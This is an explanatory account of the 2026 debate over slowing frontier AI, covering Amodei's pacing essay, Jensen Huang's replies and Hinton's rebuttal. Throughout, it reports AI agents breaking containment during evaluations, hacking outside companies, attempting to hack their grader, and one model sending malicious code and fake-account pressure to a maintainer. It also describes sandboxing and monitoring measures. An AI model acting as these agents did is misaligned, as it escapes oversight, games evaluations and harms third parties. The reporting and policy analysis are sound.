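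Four days later Coxon's former boss, Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which calls for pacing and gives two reasons why he changed his mind. The first is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build the next. He says progress has been drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly for this reason, and could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems.

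His second reason is the OpenAI breach. The agents had worked as a group, with some sacrificing themselves for the others, and had tried to hack the program that graded them. They did little damage, but Amodei thinks a more capable group with the same faults could do a great deal. He worries that within six to twelve months such a group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This forecast is his judgment, and the essay offers no calculation for it. He also says that other companies, including Anthropic, have had less severe incidents than OpenAI's.

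Amodei also explains why he thought a pause made little sense in 2023. Models then were not good enough at deceiving people or acting on their own for researchers to learn much about those dangers by studying them. Current models are, so he thinks an extra year or two of studying them would greatly reduce the risk.

He proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators lasting access like that of its own employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in this way.
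2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and asked governments to require it of other companies. Evaluators make it possible to check a promise to slow down, but they do not slow anything down by themselves, and nobody had yet made a promise that included a number. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*, calls the measures modest but notes that no lab had previously committed to any without waiting for the others.

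### How much slowing China allows

Puel writes that in January 2026 Amodei considered slowing down basically impossible because autocracies would carry on regardless. By September he thought democracies could slow down, but only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, as *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarizes his position. Amodei agrees with Treasury Secretary Bessent that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. He expects those projects to take risks with AI that American companies are trying to prevent and, if they get away with it, to give China the power to dominate democracies militarily, for instance with drones.

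Amodei accepts most of the racing argument but rejects its conclusion, because a country that is ahead can use up some of its lead. He also fears China much more than Huang does. He told CBS that he has "a hawkish position on China" (Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). Huang had said in 2025 that it made no difference in the end who got there first.

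The limit is tight because, in December 2025, Huang put the American lead in models at about six months. If that estimate is right, and Chinese developers follow the path the Americans would have taken, six months behind, American companies can reach any given level of capability up to six months later than they would have and still be first. They could stop for six months or spread the delay over several years. Amodei wants a year or two. To get that without falling behind, the United States would need a longer lead than Huang's estimate, or China would have to slow down as well. An agreement or measures to hold China back might achieve that. Willison reports that Anthropic had already called in July for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation (training a model on the answers of someone else's model).

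Bauschard objects that Amodei never says what kind of lead he means. One country could have the best model while the other has more robots and more factories using AI. This is a serious problem for the proposal because the size of the lead determines how much companies may slow down. Bauschard also accuses Amodei of assuming, whenever he discusses China, that AI will stay obedient. That seems unfair, because Amodei treats China losing control of AI and China succeeding with it as separate dangers.

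Amodei has commercial interests too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with him that commercial racing is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The leading company can gain from rules that hold everyone to the same speed. But a company promoting its growth to investors also has some reason not to ask for slower growth.

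### What Altman, Musk and Hassabis agreed to

Altman answered within hours. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," he wrote on X, in a post quoted in *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026). He promised that OpenAI would also take the first step, giving independent evaluators employee-like access. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that he also told employees OpenAI was considering slower development.

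Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, wrote "Dario is right", then reminded readers of his own warnings that human-level AI is a greater risk than nuclear weapons. The endorsement included no commitment from xAI and didn't specify which of Amodei's claims Musk meant.

The evidence on Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, is secondhand. *AI 속도조절론에 선 그은 엔비디아 "새로운 규제 불필요"* (박, 2026), in the Korean newspaper Financial News, lists him among the executives who posted that Amodei was right. DeepTech深科技's *黄仁勋回应AI减速论* (2026) reports that he agreed with the general direction. Both articles paraphrase him. One of the hosts at the All-In Summit separately credited him with proposing a regulator modeled on FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulatory body.

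None of these endorsements was a call for a pause, and Amodei had written that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Altman and Musk also did not back any particular law in their quoted remarks.

President Trump rejected the idea. While in Ireland, he said it would hand China an advantage, and on 14 September he called it a "sick conspiracy" on his social network. He wrote that China was the only country pleased by it, and that whoever wins in AI wins. According to Grech, neither Altman nor Musk had defended the idea again by 17 September.

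### The All-In Summit, 14 September

Huang gave his first long answer to the essay the same day, at a Los Angeles conference run by the hosts of the *All-In* podcast, one of whom was David Sacks. The Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn published a translation of much of the conversation in 龙's article *黄仁勋发声*.

Huang began by saying that everyone must take the essay's safety concerns very seriously, but that its predictions had no basis in science. He praised Coxon's "great courage", but also said that AI companies should work quietly and keep things in-house until they are ready to release them.

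Huang tried to discredit the predictions by citing older ones. Forecasters had said that AI would replace radiologists within five years, write 90 percent of code within six to twelve months, and eliminate half of entry-level jobs within six to nine months. People had also called GPT-2 and Llama 3 too dangerous to release. Huang said all of these claims had been wrong and that somebody should be held to account.

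People in AI do often expect things too soon. Radiologists are still in demand, though Huang added that AI now reads scans throughout the field. The forecast about code looks more premature than wrong, since by the end of 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading labs. Most of these predictions were about jobs and how quickly businesses would adopt AI, so they are little help in judging whether a group of agents that has already broken into two companies could do more harm if it were more capable.

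Huang gave a more technical answer on recursive self-improvement, describing it as a combination of familiar methods. A model can learn from examples in its instructions, build up skills, review its own mistakes, practice by trial and error, and train on data generated by another model. Engineers can adapt it with LoRA, a technique that saves computation by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the rest unchanged, and later retrain the whole model on what it has gathered. He complained that people were "weaponizing" the term to suggest a process spiraling out of control. He said a company can do all this internally, but before releasing a product it has to evaluate and test it and make sure nothing has got worse.

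Huang is probably right that the individual steps are ordinary. But Amodei is concerned about how fast they work in combination, and together they can still go faster than people can check them. A test before release also comes too late to prevent the kind of accident that prompted the essay, because OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal evaluation.

Huang discussed the accidents, mentioning four at one lab and a major one at another. He wanted engineers to find the root cause of each, decide what they could have done differently, and add better sandboxes (sealed test environments) and constant monitoring. He was willing to bet that the labs could prevent each from happening again. He said that if a lab concluded it did not understand what had happened and could not control its systems, outside engineers should go in and help.

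This is a sensible procedure, but it takes time. Amodei's essay links to the evaluator METR's investigation of the OpenAI breach, which is dated 26 August, five weeks after the disclosure. If new models arrive faster than engineers can finish such work, Huang's own method is a reason for pacing. Huang also accepted outside evaluators. DeepTech深科技 reports that he compared them to financial auditors, wanted more than one, and thought companies building an extraordinary technology should meet extraordinary standards. That is close to Amodei's first step, the only one Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to take.

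Huang said regulation should deal with problems that have actually occurred, and that all of those had come from the frontier labs because they have the most computing power. He said a high-school student or a startup could not cause such problems, because nobody on Earth outside the frontier labs had enough computing power. In April he had dismissed Patel's worry about selling chips by saying that China already had enough computing power to be dangerous. The two statements are consistent if Chinese developers count as frontier labs. But if computing power makes a lab dangerous, then limiting chips limits the danger, which is the reasoning behind export controls.

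When the hosts turned to China, Huang said the contest was about who uses the technology well. Much of the basic science of electricity came from Europeans such as Maxwell, Volta and Ampère, but America profited most by applying it widely. Likewise, he said, a Chinese open-weight model belongs to anyone who downloads it. This comparison gives little support to racing at the frontier, since slowing frontier development would not stop Americans from using existing models.

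### Trump's telephone call

Partway through the interview, Huang's phone rang, and he put President Trump on speaker. "The robots will not be taking over," Trump told the audience. "The whole thing is a hoax" (Scribner, 2026, *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call*). Trump called data centers the oil of the next 20 or 25 years and said that opposition to AI helped people who did not want America to succeed, possibly "political people" or China. Huang replied, "We're not going to let that happen, sir" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump phoned Jensen Huang onstage at the All-In Summit*).

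Accounts differ on whether Huang adopted the word "hoax". Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, writes that he did not. But 龙 reports that Huang said after the call that it took courage for Trump to see through "this hoax" when polls were against him. According to DeepTech深科技, Trump applied the word to the campaign against data centers, so Huang may have been agreeing with him about that campaign and not about every warning of catastrophe.

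### "If they feel that their company is out of control"

According to Scribner's report, Huang also said at the summit that labs should stop or slow down "if they feel that their company is out of control". Dina's headline dates the remark to August, and the article places it weeks before the CBS interview. But the article also links it to Trump's call at the All-In Summit, which took place on 14 September. The transcript shows that Huang made the remark at the summit, in his first long answer, which begins two minutes and 14 seconds into the recording and comes well before the call.

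In the Chinese transcript, Huang says that the companies *can* voluntarily pause and slow down if they feel they have lost control. That is permission, whereas Scribner's "should" is advice. A translation is not enough to establish which verb Huang used, but both versions contain the same condition.

Dina considers the remark close to what the pacing proposals ask for and the opposite of what Huang told CBS. The two statements, made four days apart, are easy to reconcile as one rule: a company should go fast if its systems are under control and slow down if they aren't. Amodei goes further and wants every frontier company to act as if the OpenAI breach had happened to it, with outsiders checking. Under Huang's rule, each company judges itself, and one that admits to a problem has to stop alone while its competitors carry on, so competition discourages companies from admitting problems.

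### Dreamforce, 15 September

Huang and Amodei spoke the next day at Dreamforce, the annual conference of the software company Salesforce in San Francisco. Amodei repeated his three steps and said that pacing did not mean freezing the technology. Huang said that safety was the top priority but also an engineering problem, and that companies could have both speed and safety. He argued that AI is complicated but still a computing system, so engineers can build the right environment to test it in. He added that a company can decline to release a product if it is not sure the product is safe.

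Huang saw no need for new laws. 박 reports him saying that the market already exerts control, and IANS's *AI poses 'zero' pc risk of world's end by 2030* (2026) adds that he considered safety each company's own engineering responsibility. Companies lose business when their products harm customers, but the market does much less to protect bystanders. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and Modal Labs during a test, when there was no product for customers to refuse.

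## 18 to 20 September 2026: the CBS interview

Jo Ling Kent, who covers business and technology for CBS News, interviewed Huang for *Sunday Morning*, the network's weekly magazine program. CBS released the interview in stages, so his sentence about speed made news two days before CBS released most of its context.

### The question, the answer and the versions

In the excerpt of Friday 18 September, Kent asked whether progress in AI should slow down, and whether slowing down might hurt America's position against China. Huang said, "We should go as fast as we can, irrespective of anybody else." According to Free Press Journal, he then said that Nvidia would never ship a product before it was ready or deliver anything unsafe, and that nobody was asking it to. He said people expected the industry to succeed and help make America prosperous.

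Kent had asked whether AI should slow down, which is largely a question about safety, and how that would affect America's position, which is a question about China. Trump had argued against a slowdown that week by saying it would hand China an advantage. Huang also opposed a slowdown, but he did not give China as the reason.

Reports differ on how his remark ended. Free Press Journal quotes him as saying "anybody else", while Dina writes "anyone else" but only when summarizing the remark. The meaning is the same, but "anybody else" is therefore the wording to use.

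CBS put the excerpt on its website on Friday 18 September and also posted it as an *Evening News* clip, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says we should go* (2026). The full interview aired on Sunday 20 September, and a 46-minute version went online the same day. CBS's Sunday article, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* (2026), led with the extinction warnings instead of speed.

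The fullest account of that long version is in Chinese, in Huxiu's *黄仁勋专访火力全开* (2026). The page's summary wrongly dates the interview to 2024 and attributes it to *60 Minutes*, a different CBS program. The article itself gives the correct program dates, and its translated quotations match the English ones that other outlets printed. Huxiu is the only source for several of Huang's longer answers below.

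### "Not faster than we should"

Huang told Kent, "We should go as fast as we can, but not faster than we should," according to *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026). He also said, "If we're compromising safety, that can't happen."

Under this rule, developers should go as fast as they can or as fast as is safe, whichever is slower. Amodei could accept that. He thinks the safe speed has fallen below the possible one, so developers should slow down. Huang evidently thinks it hasn't, or that better engineering can raise the safe speed quickly enough. They disagree over an estimate of the safe speed, which the rule doesn't provide. Neither Hong nor Huxiu reports Huang offering a way to tell when a company has gone too fast.

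The promise in Friday's excerpt never to ship anything unsafe is a weaker limit than "not faster than we should", because it does not cover accidents during testing like OpenAI's. Google had since confirmed another such accident, in which its Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity evaluation after unexpectedly gaining internet access. Free Press Journal reports that Google said the model stopped each intrusion once it recognized that the systems were real, and that the company does not count the episode as misalignment. "Not faster than we should" is the more important qualification because it can also cover work inside the lab.

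Huang became even stricter over the next few days. He told the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein that labs unable to control their models should not ship them, and he again backed auditors, as Dina reported in *'Don't ship the product'* (2026). On 24 September, Roach reported in *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'* (2026) that Huang had said this about labs whose experiments are unsafe. His stated position is harsher than anything in Amodei's essay, which opposes halting. But unless outsiders can check the labs, it leaves each lab to judge itself, as his rule at the All-In Summit did.

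According to Huxiu, Huang also told Kent that the frontier companies were turning from laboratories into product companies and had to move more research, researchers and computing power into safety. He compared them to the airline business, where he said more people work on safety than on designing new aircraft.

Taken literally, that comparison would require large changes at the labs. A hypothetical lab with 1,000 researchers, 100 of them working on safety, would need more than 500 on safety to match Huang's airlines. That would leave fewer than 500 to build new capabilities, down from 900. Progress might not fall in proportion, since AI now does a growing share of the research and the lab could hire more people instead of moving the ones it has. Still, shifting people and chips on that scale is about the most direct form of pacing. Huang seems to have recommended a good part of what Amodei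 wants, though he rejected the name for it.

### "A 0% chance"

Huang told Kent that there was "a 0% chance" that 2030 would be the end of the world. *Jensen Huang says AI doesn’t need any more regulation* (Mark, 2026) reposts a Guardian report that treats this as an answer to Coxon, who had written that superhuman AI could kill off humanity within the decade.

If AI posed no danger, a year spent making it safer would be a year of benefits lost. Even a very small risk undermines that argument against delay. With about eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-thousand chance that AI kills everyone means an expected loss of eight million lives. A delay that removed a tenth of that risk would save 800,000 lives in expectation. Huang was probably speaking loosely, as people do when they say "zero chance". Dina points out that the labs themselves publish capability thresholds and risk estimates,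 which would have little use if the risk were known to be zero.

The figure also covers only one outcome by one date. A slower pace before 2030 might be worthwhile because of what could happen in 2035, and Amodei's botnet forecast was about hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, with most of humanity surviving. Huang did not say that those risks were zero, and Hong reports that he called concerns about safety legitimate.

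Huxiu reports that Kent asked Huang several times whether he agreed with Trump that the fear was a hoax. Huang avoided the word but said that the people spreading the fear "must be doing it for ulterior reasons", and that he did not know what those reasons were.

### The claim that the labs want relief from the law

Huang had a theory about one motive for AI companies' talk of doomsday. "They're actually not asking for more laws," he said. "They're asking to be relieved of the laws we do have." On this theory, such talk would persuade lawmakers to replace the ordinary rules, under which a company pays for the harm it does, with special rules that are more lenient toward AI companies.

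Kent had asked why AI should not have its own version of the Food and Drug Administration or the Federal Aviation Administration, according to Huxiu. Huang asked what was missing from existing law. He listed laws on cybersecurity and unauthorized access, liability for damages, product liability, and contracts that promise customers a certain level of service. "We have plenty of laws, so let's apply those first," he said, in the wording Mark reposts. Hong notes that Trump had also said existing civil and criminal law could deal with AI.

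Huang had been more open to new rules in June, when he told the Associated Press that AI needed some government regulation and safety standards (Boak, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says society needs 'new social norms'*). By mid-September he said that market forces could manage the risks (Ingham, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI needs no new laws or regulations*). At an AI meeting held by King Charles, he told lawmakers to regulate products (Stanciuc, 2026, *Regulate the products*). After the CBS broadcast, he said he was not opposed to regulation but considered the current alarm a "distraction" (Roach). These positions differ less than they seem to if he accepts regulation in principle but wants prosecutors and courts to act first.

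The suspicion that a company might want a regulator for protection has some basis. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court threw out most of an injured patient's state-law claims against the maker of a heart catheter because the Food and Drug Administration had approved the device. An AI company with a federal certificate for its model could hope for similar treatment. Established companies in many industries have welcomed federal rules partly for this reason.

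But Amodei's proposals, which Altman had endorsed in general terms, do not ask for that:

- **Outside evaluators.** People with lasting access inside a company would make it easier to prove that the company knew about a danger. That increases its exposure to lawsuits. Making such access compulsory, as Anthropic wanted, would take a new law.
- **Common safety standards.** A court could treat a standard as the level of care that a reasonable company takes. A lab that fell short would be easier to sue, although one that met the standard would have a better defense.
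- **Limits on the rate of progress.** Here the companies might well need relief from a law. Competitors who agree to restrict what they produce risk breaking antitrust law, which is probably the legal difficulty Amodei had in mind.
- **Agreements with authoritarian governments.** These would not change what an American company owes to somebody it has harmed.

Huang listed laws on hacking, damages and defective products, and nothing in the three steps would excuse a lab from them. He would have had a good point if he had been talking about antitrust, because smaller companies have reason to worry about rules that the largest ones write together. Ingham reports that Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, objected to the idea of labs setting standards jointly.

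His underlying question, what existing law lacks, still deserves an answer. Product liability and service contracts are a poor fit for the OpenAI breach because it happened in a test. The main federal law against hacking punishes people who break into a computer intentionally, and nobody has suggested that OpenAI's staff intended this. The companies that the agents attacked could sue for negligence, but they could recover only what the breach cost them, which was little. The Gemini intrusions may have cost the victims even less, if they stopped as Google described. Damages depend on the harm already done, but the worry about these accidents is what a more capable model would do next time.

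At the other extreme, the harm may exceed what the company could ever pay. If a lab with $50 billion in assets causes $300 billion of damage, it goes bankrupt, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no reason to care about the remaining $250 billion. (The figures are invented, though Amodei's forecast was in that range.) Liability works well for harms between those extremes, which describes most consumer products and perhaps most of today's AI. That is a decent argument for enforcing liability, as Huang wants, but the call for pacing arose from accidents at the small extreme and fear of harm at the large one.

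Huxiu reports that Huang also said a lab whose software touches somebody else's cloud should tell those affected, and that labs should publish their accidents so the whole industry can learn. That same week, according to Free Press Journal, OpenAI introduced a formal framework for disclosing misalignment and conceded that the industry could not safely keep scaling at full speed indefinitely. A voluntary framework only works for companies that choose to have one, and the labs with the most to hide have the most reason not to. Victims can't sue over an accident until they know it happened.

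Kent also asked why the public should trust the judgment of a man whose company sells the chips. Huang answered that Nvidia's success depends directly on people deploying its products safely, Huxiu reports. That is true when an accident is bad enough to scare off buyers. But under the laws he wants to rely on, the lab that runs a model would usually be taken to court rather than the company that sold it general-purpose chips.

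### What the sentence can mean

News outlets differed on whom Huang meant by "we". CBS News wrote that he wanted "tech companies" to push forward. Free Press Journal took him to mean the United States, and Dina took him to mean the industry.

If Huang meant Nvidia by "we", he was making something close to an ordinary business promise that Nvidia will develop chips as fast as it can, whatever its competitors and customers do. He would not have been saying how fast Anthropic should train its next model. The remark about never shipping unready products fits this reading best. But Kent had asked about AI progress as a whole, and a reply about chip design would not have answered the question.

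If Huang meant the industry, "anybody else" could be the governments and critics outside it, or the Chinese industry if he meant only the American one. It could even be Amodei, in which case Huang would be advising chief executives to ignore news that Anthropic may slow down.

Reading "we" as the United States fits the question better, because Kent had asked about America and China, and Huang went on to talk about American prosperity. But a country doesn't have a single speed, because companies decide how fast to train models, and the federal government can restrain them, help them or leave them alone. As national policy, "we should go as fast as we can" mostly means that the government should not hold the companies back.

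"Irrespective" makes a bigger difference, and it can bear at least three meanings.

**Huang may have meant that speed is right whatever China does.** If so, China's progress is not his reason for speed, and he has given up the racing argument and kept only the argument from benefits. Anyone who quotes the sentence to show that America must outrun China would be misreading it.

**No rival's slowdown should change American plans.** On this narrower view, the US could still speed up in response to China's progress, but should never slow down because China had. Someone who wants the largest possible lead might think this way. But if Beijing knows that Washington will carry on at full speed regardless, it loses one of the main reasons to slow down, which is that the US might do the same in return. The argument for racing depends on the rival not slowing down, and a country that follows this policy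 makes that more likely. The same applies to two competing companies.

**No agreement is worth waiting for.** On this view, the argument for racing still holds because a deal with China might take years or prove impossible to verify, so America should press on in the meantime. That reason would weaken if the prospects for a deal improved. America could also hold talks while moving fast. Huang had favored global standards in 2025, and in April he told Patel that American and Chinese researchers should agree on what not to use AI for. He would soon have a chance to raise such matters. NOWnews' *證實獲邀川習國宴* (2026) reports that he told CBS he would attend Trump's state dinner for the Chinese delegation that week.

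The claim that speed is right whatever China does fits the rest of the interview best. Kent's question offered Huang the racing argument, but he declined it and talked about prosperity. He had also been saying for more than a year that the AI race has no finish line. According to Huxiu, when Kent suggested that slowing down would mean losing to China, he replied that Americans would also benefit from a Chinese cure for cancer or invention in sustainable energy, and could learn from a Chinese lead in science and mathematics. People who believe mainly in the racing argument don't usually say that. His call for speed was only one spoken sentence, though, and he may not have had any of these distinctions in mind.

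### Fast at home, and chips for China

Whether the call for speed fits with selling AI chips to China depends on what the speed is for.

If faster AI is good for everyone, the two positions support each other. Nvidia's chips would then help Chinese researchers find the cure for cancer sooner, and everybody would have it. Ma reports that Huang said in October 2025 that what harms China can often harm the United States too. On the Special Competitive Studies Project's podcast, he argued that the upside of selling China AI chips clearly outweighs the concerns, according to PC Gamer's *'In China we have now dropped to zero'*. Someone who holds that view has no reason to want either country to slow down, so critics who call the combination hypocritical are wrong on that point.

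The safety half of his position is harder to apply abroad. Huang can advise a Chinese developer to go "not faster than we should", but he can't enforce it. His preferred safeguard is American liability law, and a victim in Ohio would have a hard time collecting damages from a lab in Beijing. If that law is what makes fast development safe, then selling chips to developers largely beyond its reach speeds up their work without the safeguard.

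The strain is worse if the aim is to keep a lead. Suppose the lead is six months, as Huang estimated in December 2025, and that American developers, by working as fast as they can, make 13 months of progress every 12 months. The lead then grows by a month a year. If imported chips speed up Chinese developers by the same amount, the lead stays at six months, and America has taken on any extra risk from hurrying without extending its lead. Hurrying extends the lead only if the chip sales speed up Chinese developers by less than that.

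Huang also says that he wants America to win. Boak writes that in June Huang argued it could best do so by competing openly around the world. In December he told senators in his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that "America must win the global AI competition". He tries to reconcile this with selling chips abroad by saying that America should always get the most advanced chips first and be able to get more of them than any other country.

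Getting the best chips first protects a lead for as long as the delay lasts. The promise of more chips protects it much less, because "more" could mean ten times as many as China has or only a tenth more. Huang's principle would therefore allow almost all of the advantage in computing power to disappear. That need not trouble him if winning means the world builds on Nvidia's platform. Trump meant something else when he wrote, in a post Hong quotes, "We are leading now over China, and everyone else", and promised to keep it that way.

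## September to November 2026: replies from those who want a slower pace

Few of the people who wanted a slower pace answered Huang by name. The plainest reply came from Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI. The columnist Ezra Klein raised several objections with Huang in person. Most of the other replies were general arguments, including a letter from about 400 scientists in October and a second essay by Amodei in November.

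### What Huang told Ezra Klein

Klein interviewed Huang at Nvidia's headquarters in Santa Clara, California, and the New York Times published the conversation on 23 September, three days after the CBS broadcast. They spent much of it on the OpenAI agents that had hacked Hugging Face. Dina reports that Huang saw two engineering problems in that breach: containment, since testers have to isolate agents properly, and alignment, by which he meant spelling out the methods that software must not use to reach its goal.

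Huang then considered what should happen if a model could not be contained, in a passage that TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut* quotes at length. He imagined labs admitting that a model under test "will get out, and it will damage the world". In that case, he said, "the answer is that we have to shut the labs down", because the harm to humanity would be too great. He also mentioned civil and possibly criminal liability.

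So Huang accepts that an experiment, and not only a product, could be dangerous enough to justify closing a company. But no lab is likely to say it meets his condition. After a breach, a lab will usually say that containment failed once and that engineers have fixed it, which may well be true. Most labs that have accidents will be in that position, and Huang's rule gives little guidance about them.

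Huang also supported the third-party safety auditors that the July letter from AI employees had called for. He said Nvidia puts about 80 percent of its effort into verification, checking that a chip does what its designers intended, and 20 percent into design. He said most AI labs put 80 percent into capability. He expected the labs' balance to flip and said the computing power used for evaluation could grow tenfold.

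Together, those two forecasts imply a good deal of pacing. Suppose a lab now uses 80 units of computing power on capability and 20 on evaluation. Tenfold growth in evaluation brings it to 200 units. If that is 80 percent of the new total, the total is 250 and capability gets 50. The lab would buy two and a half times as much computing power but use over a third less for capability than it does now. Huang was probably giving round numbers that he didn't mean anyone to combine. Still, if both forecasts held, Nvidia would sell far more chips and frontier AI might well advance more slowly than it otherwise would.

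But the comparison with chips is imperfect, because engineers can check a chip against a specification, and nobody has written one for how a general-purpose model should behave in every situation. A lab that spent 80 percent of its effort on checking would therefore still get less assurance than Nvidia does.

### Hinton, and whether the risk can be zero

Hinton has estimated a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will destroy humanity in the next few decades. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) reports that when Klein brought up this estimate, Huang said it was "not grounded on science". "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific," he added. He argued that such predictions do harm, for example by scaring young people out of going to college. According to Dina, Huang called Hinton's warnings irresponsible, said "all of his predictions have been wrong", and cited Hinton's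 old advice to stop training radiologists.

Hinton replied in an interview that the Guardian published on 13 October (summarized in Constantin 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). He said he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific. If you heard that a bus had a 10 percent chance of crashing, he said, "you wouldn't get on the bus". He added that rogue agents communicating with one another had seemed like science fiction only a few years earlier, and that "it's all happened".

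Hinton later also answered the charge of irresponsibility. He said the irresponsible researcher is one who believes AI may threaten human survival and keeps quiet about it, according to ifeng.com's *AI教父辛顿公开反驳黄仁勋* (2026).

Huang is right that Hinton's number doesn't come from research. Hinton told CNN in August that estimates like his are a "wild guess", because there isn't enough evidence to calculate a precise probability. His estimate has also varied. Eight days after the Guardian interview, *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI* (Alpañés, 2026) quoted him in its headline as putting the chance that AI "will destroy us" at 1 percent. Anyone using Hinton's figure in a calculation would have to choose between values that differ by a factor of ten or more.

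Huang demanded science from Hinton to support his 10 percent estimate but offered none for his own "0% chance", which is the more precise claim. If the evidence is too thin to support 10 percent, it is also too thin to support zero. Hinton's failed forecast about radiologists is a reason to expect his timing to be too early, and perhaps to lower his estimate, but not to lower it to zero.

The two men were also talking about different periods. Huang's zero covered the years up to 2030. Spread evenly over thirty years, a 10 percent risk comes to about a third of a percentage point a year, or roughly 1.4 percent by the end of 2030. That is the size of number Huang would have to rule out, and it is small enough that a confident person might round it down in conversation. (Hinton probably wouldn't spread the risk evenly. He told the Guardian that people have only "a couple of years to adapt".)

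Hinton's bus comparison is less decisive than it sounds, because waiting for another bus takes a few minutes, while people die when better medicine is delayed. Huang could fairly say that the example leaves out those deaths. His better argument doesn't depend on any probability. Hong (2026) reports in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil* that, at a G20 event earlier in September, Huang said governments should regulate "actual and pragmatic harm" and leave aside "hypothetical, theoretical harm". He compared AI to cars, which became safer as the technology advanced.

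People have made most technologies safe by fixing problems after they appear. Engineers study a crash and change the next model, sometimes because lawmakers require it. This is also cheaper than guarding against every imaginable danger. Hinton objected to relying on this approach for AI: "If it takes over, you don't get a second chance."

The disagreement over zero mostly comes down to whether people would get that chance.

 

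Learning from accidents works if the small ones come first and are enough of a warning. The July breach partly supports both men. It did little damage and taught the labs something about containment, as Huang would expect. But people had recently called that kind of event science fiction, and one small accident doesn't show that the next will be small.

On the day the Guardian interview appeared, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, joined about 400 scientists in calling for an international body to set containment standards for models that can hack and to record each failure. Huang had told Klein that containment was one of the two problems, and had told CBS that labs should publish their accidents. He and the scientists want much the same information, but he would rely on the labs to provide it.

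### Who profits from which warning

Critics often reply that Huang sells the chips. He responds that the labs have their own motives. He told CBS that they must have "ulterior reasons", and told Klein it was new to him that chief executives wanted exemptions from antitrust or product liability law in order to slow down.

Huang has a point about antitrust. TechSpot reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI face a lawsuit over an agreement to slow AI development, which the plaintiffs call self-serving and designed to limit competition. Outsiders can't easily tell a safety agreement from a cartel. A limit set by lawmakers would avoid much of this difficulty, because the companies wouldn't need an agreement with each other.

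The accusation about motives doesn't fit some of Huang's critics well. Hinton doesn't run an AI company, and although Amodei does, his warnings are an odd way to attract investors. Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, remarks that if the AI bubble bursts, Anthropic's new shareholders can't complain that Amodei didn't warn them. A cynic could answer that calling a product dangerous also advertises its power.

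Nvidia's own interest became more complicated in September. Bomey (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, reported on 10 September that Huang had dismissed recent fears as a way for the cybersecurity sector to win business. On 28 September Nvidia launched its Open Agent Safety Platform, which has two main parts:

- **OpenShell** puts AI agents in isolated environments and restricts their access to files, tools, networks and passwords.
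- **Sentry** watches the agents from outside, on separate Nvidia chips called data processing units. Nvidia says it can quarantine an agent within milliseconds of an attempt to cross its boundary.

Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice president, said the platform could have stopped the attack on Hugging Face if frontier labs had used it early on to evaluate models. By then Nvidia owned Hugging Face, according to TechSpot.

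Nvidia now had a motive to exaggerate the danger, by the reasoning Huang used on 10 September. That reasoning was poor then and would be poor now, because people can profit from reports of a real danger, as locksmiths do when burglaries are in the news.

Hong notes that building AI at full speed sells chips and that protection against rogue agents would sell them too. Nvidia therefore gains from anything that uses more computing power, and a slower pace would hurt it mainly if labs cut back on training without spending more on evaluation. This weakens the objection a little, as does the judgment of a frequent critic, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, his commentary on the April interview, he complained that Huang "tries to have many things both ways" but concluded that Huang "mostly believes the things he is arguing".

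Huang's and Amodei's profits are a good reason not to take either man's word for anything. An action that requires a company to give something up is better evidence than its chief executive's statements, and OpenAI provided an example that autumn.

### Building a model and shipping it

Huang told Klein, "If your product is not ready to ship, don't ship the product." Before a lab releases a model to customers, it trains and tests the model, and its staff may use it to write code or do research. An agent with access to tools and networks can do damage at any of these stages, so a company can have an accident even if it never ships anything unsafe.

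In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models, described a British test from that July in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. During the test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted, so the case is evidence only of what can happen in a test.

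Huang's best answer would be that this was a failure of containment. The test ran with internet access and with the model's cybersecurity safeguards turned off, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*. In a sealed environment, the model could not have reached a real project. That is a fair criticism of the setup, and better sandboxes would probably prevent many such accidents.

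When the institute ran the scenario again, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. Yet when the researchers asked it separately, the model often answered that attacking would be harmful. Containment doesn't explain these results. Huang had described alignment as telling software what is off limits, but that was not enough here, because the model could often identify the limit and attacked anyway. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

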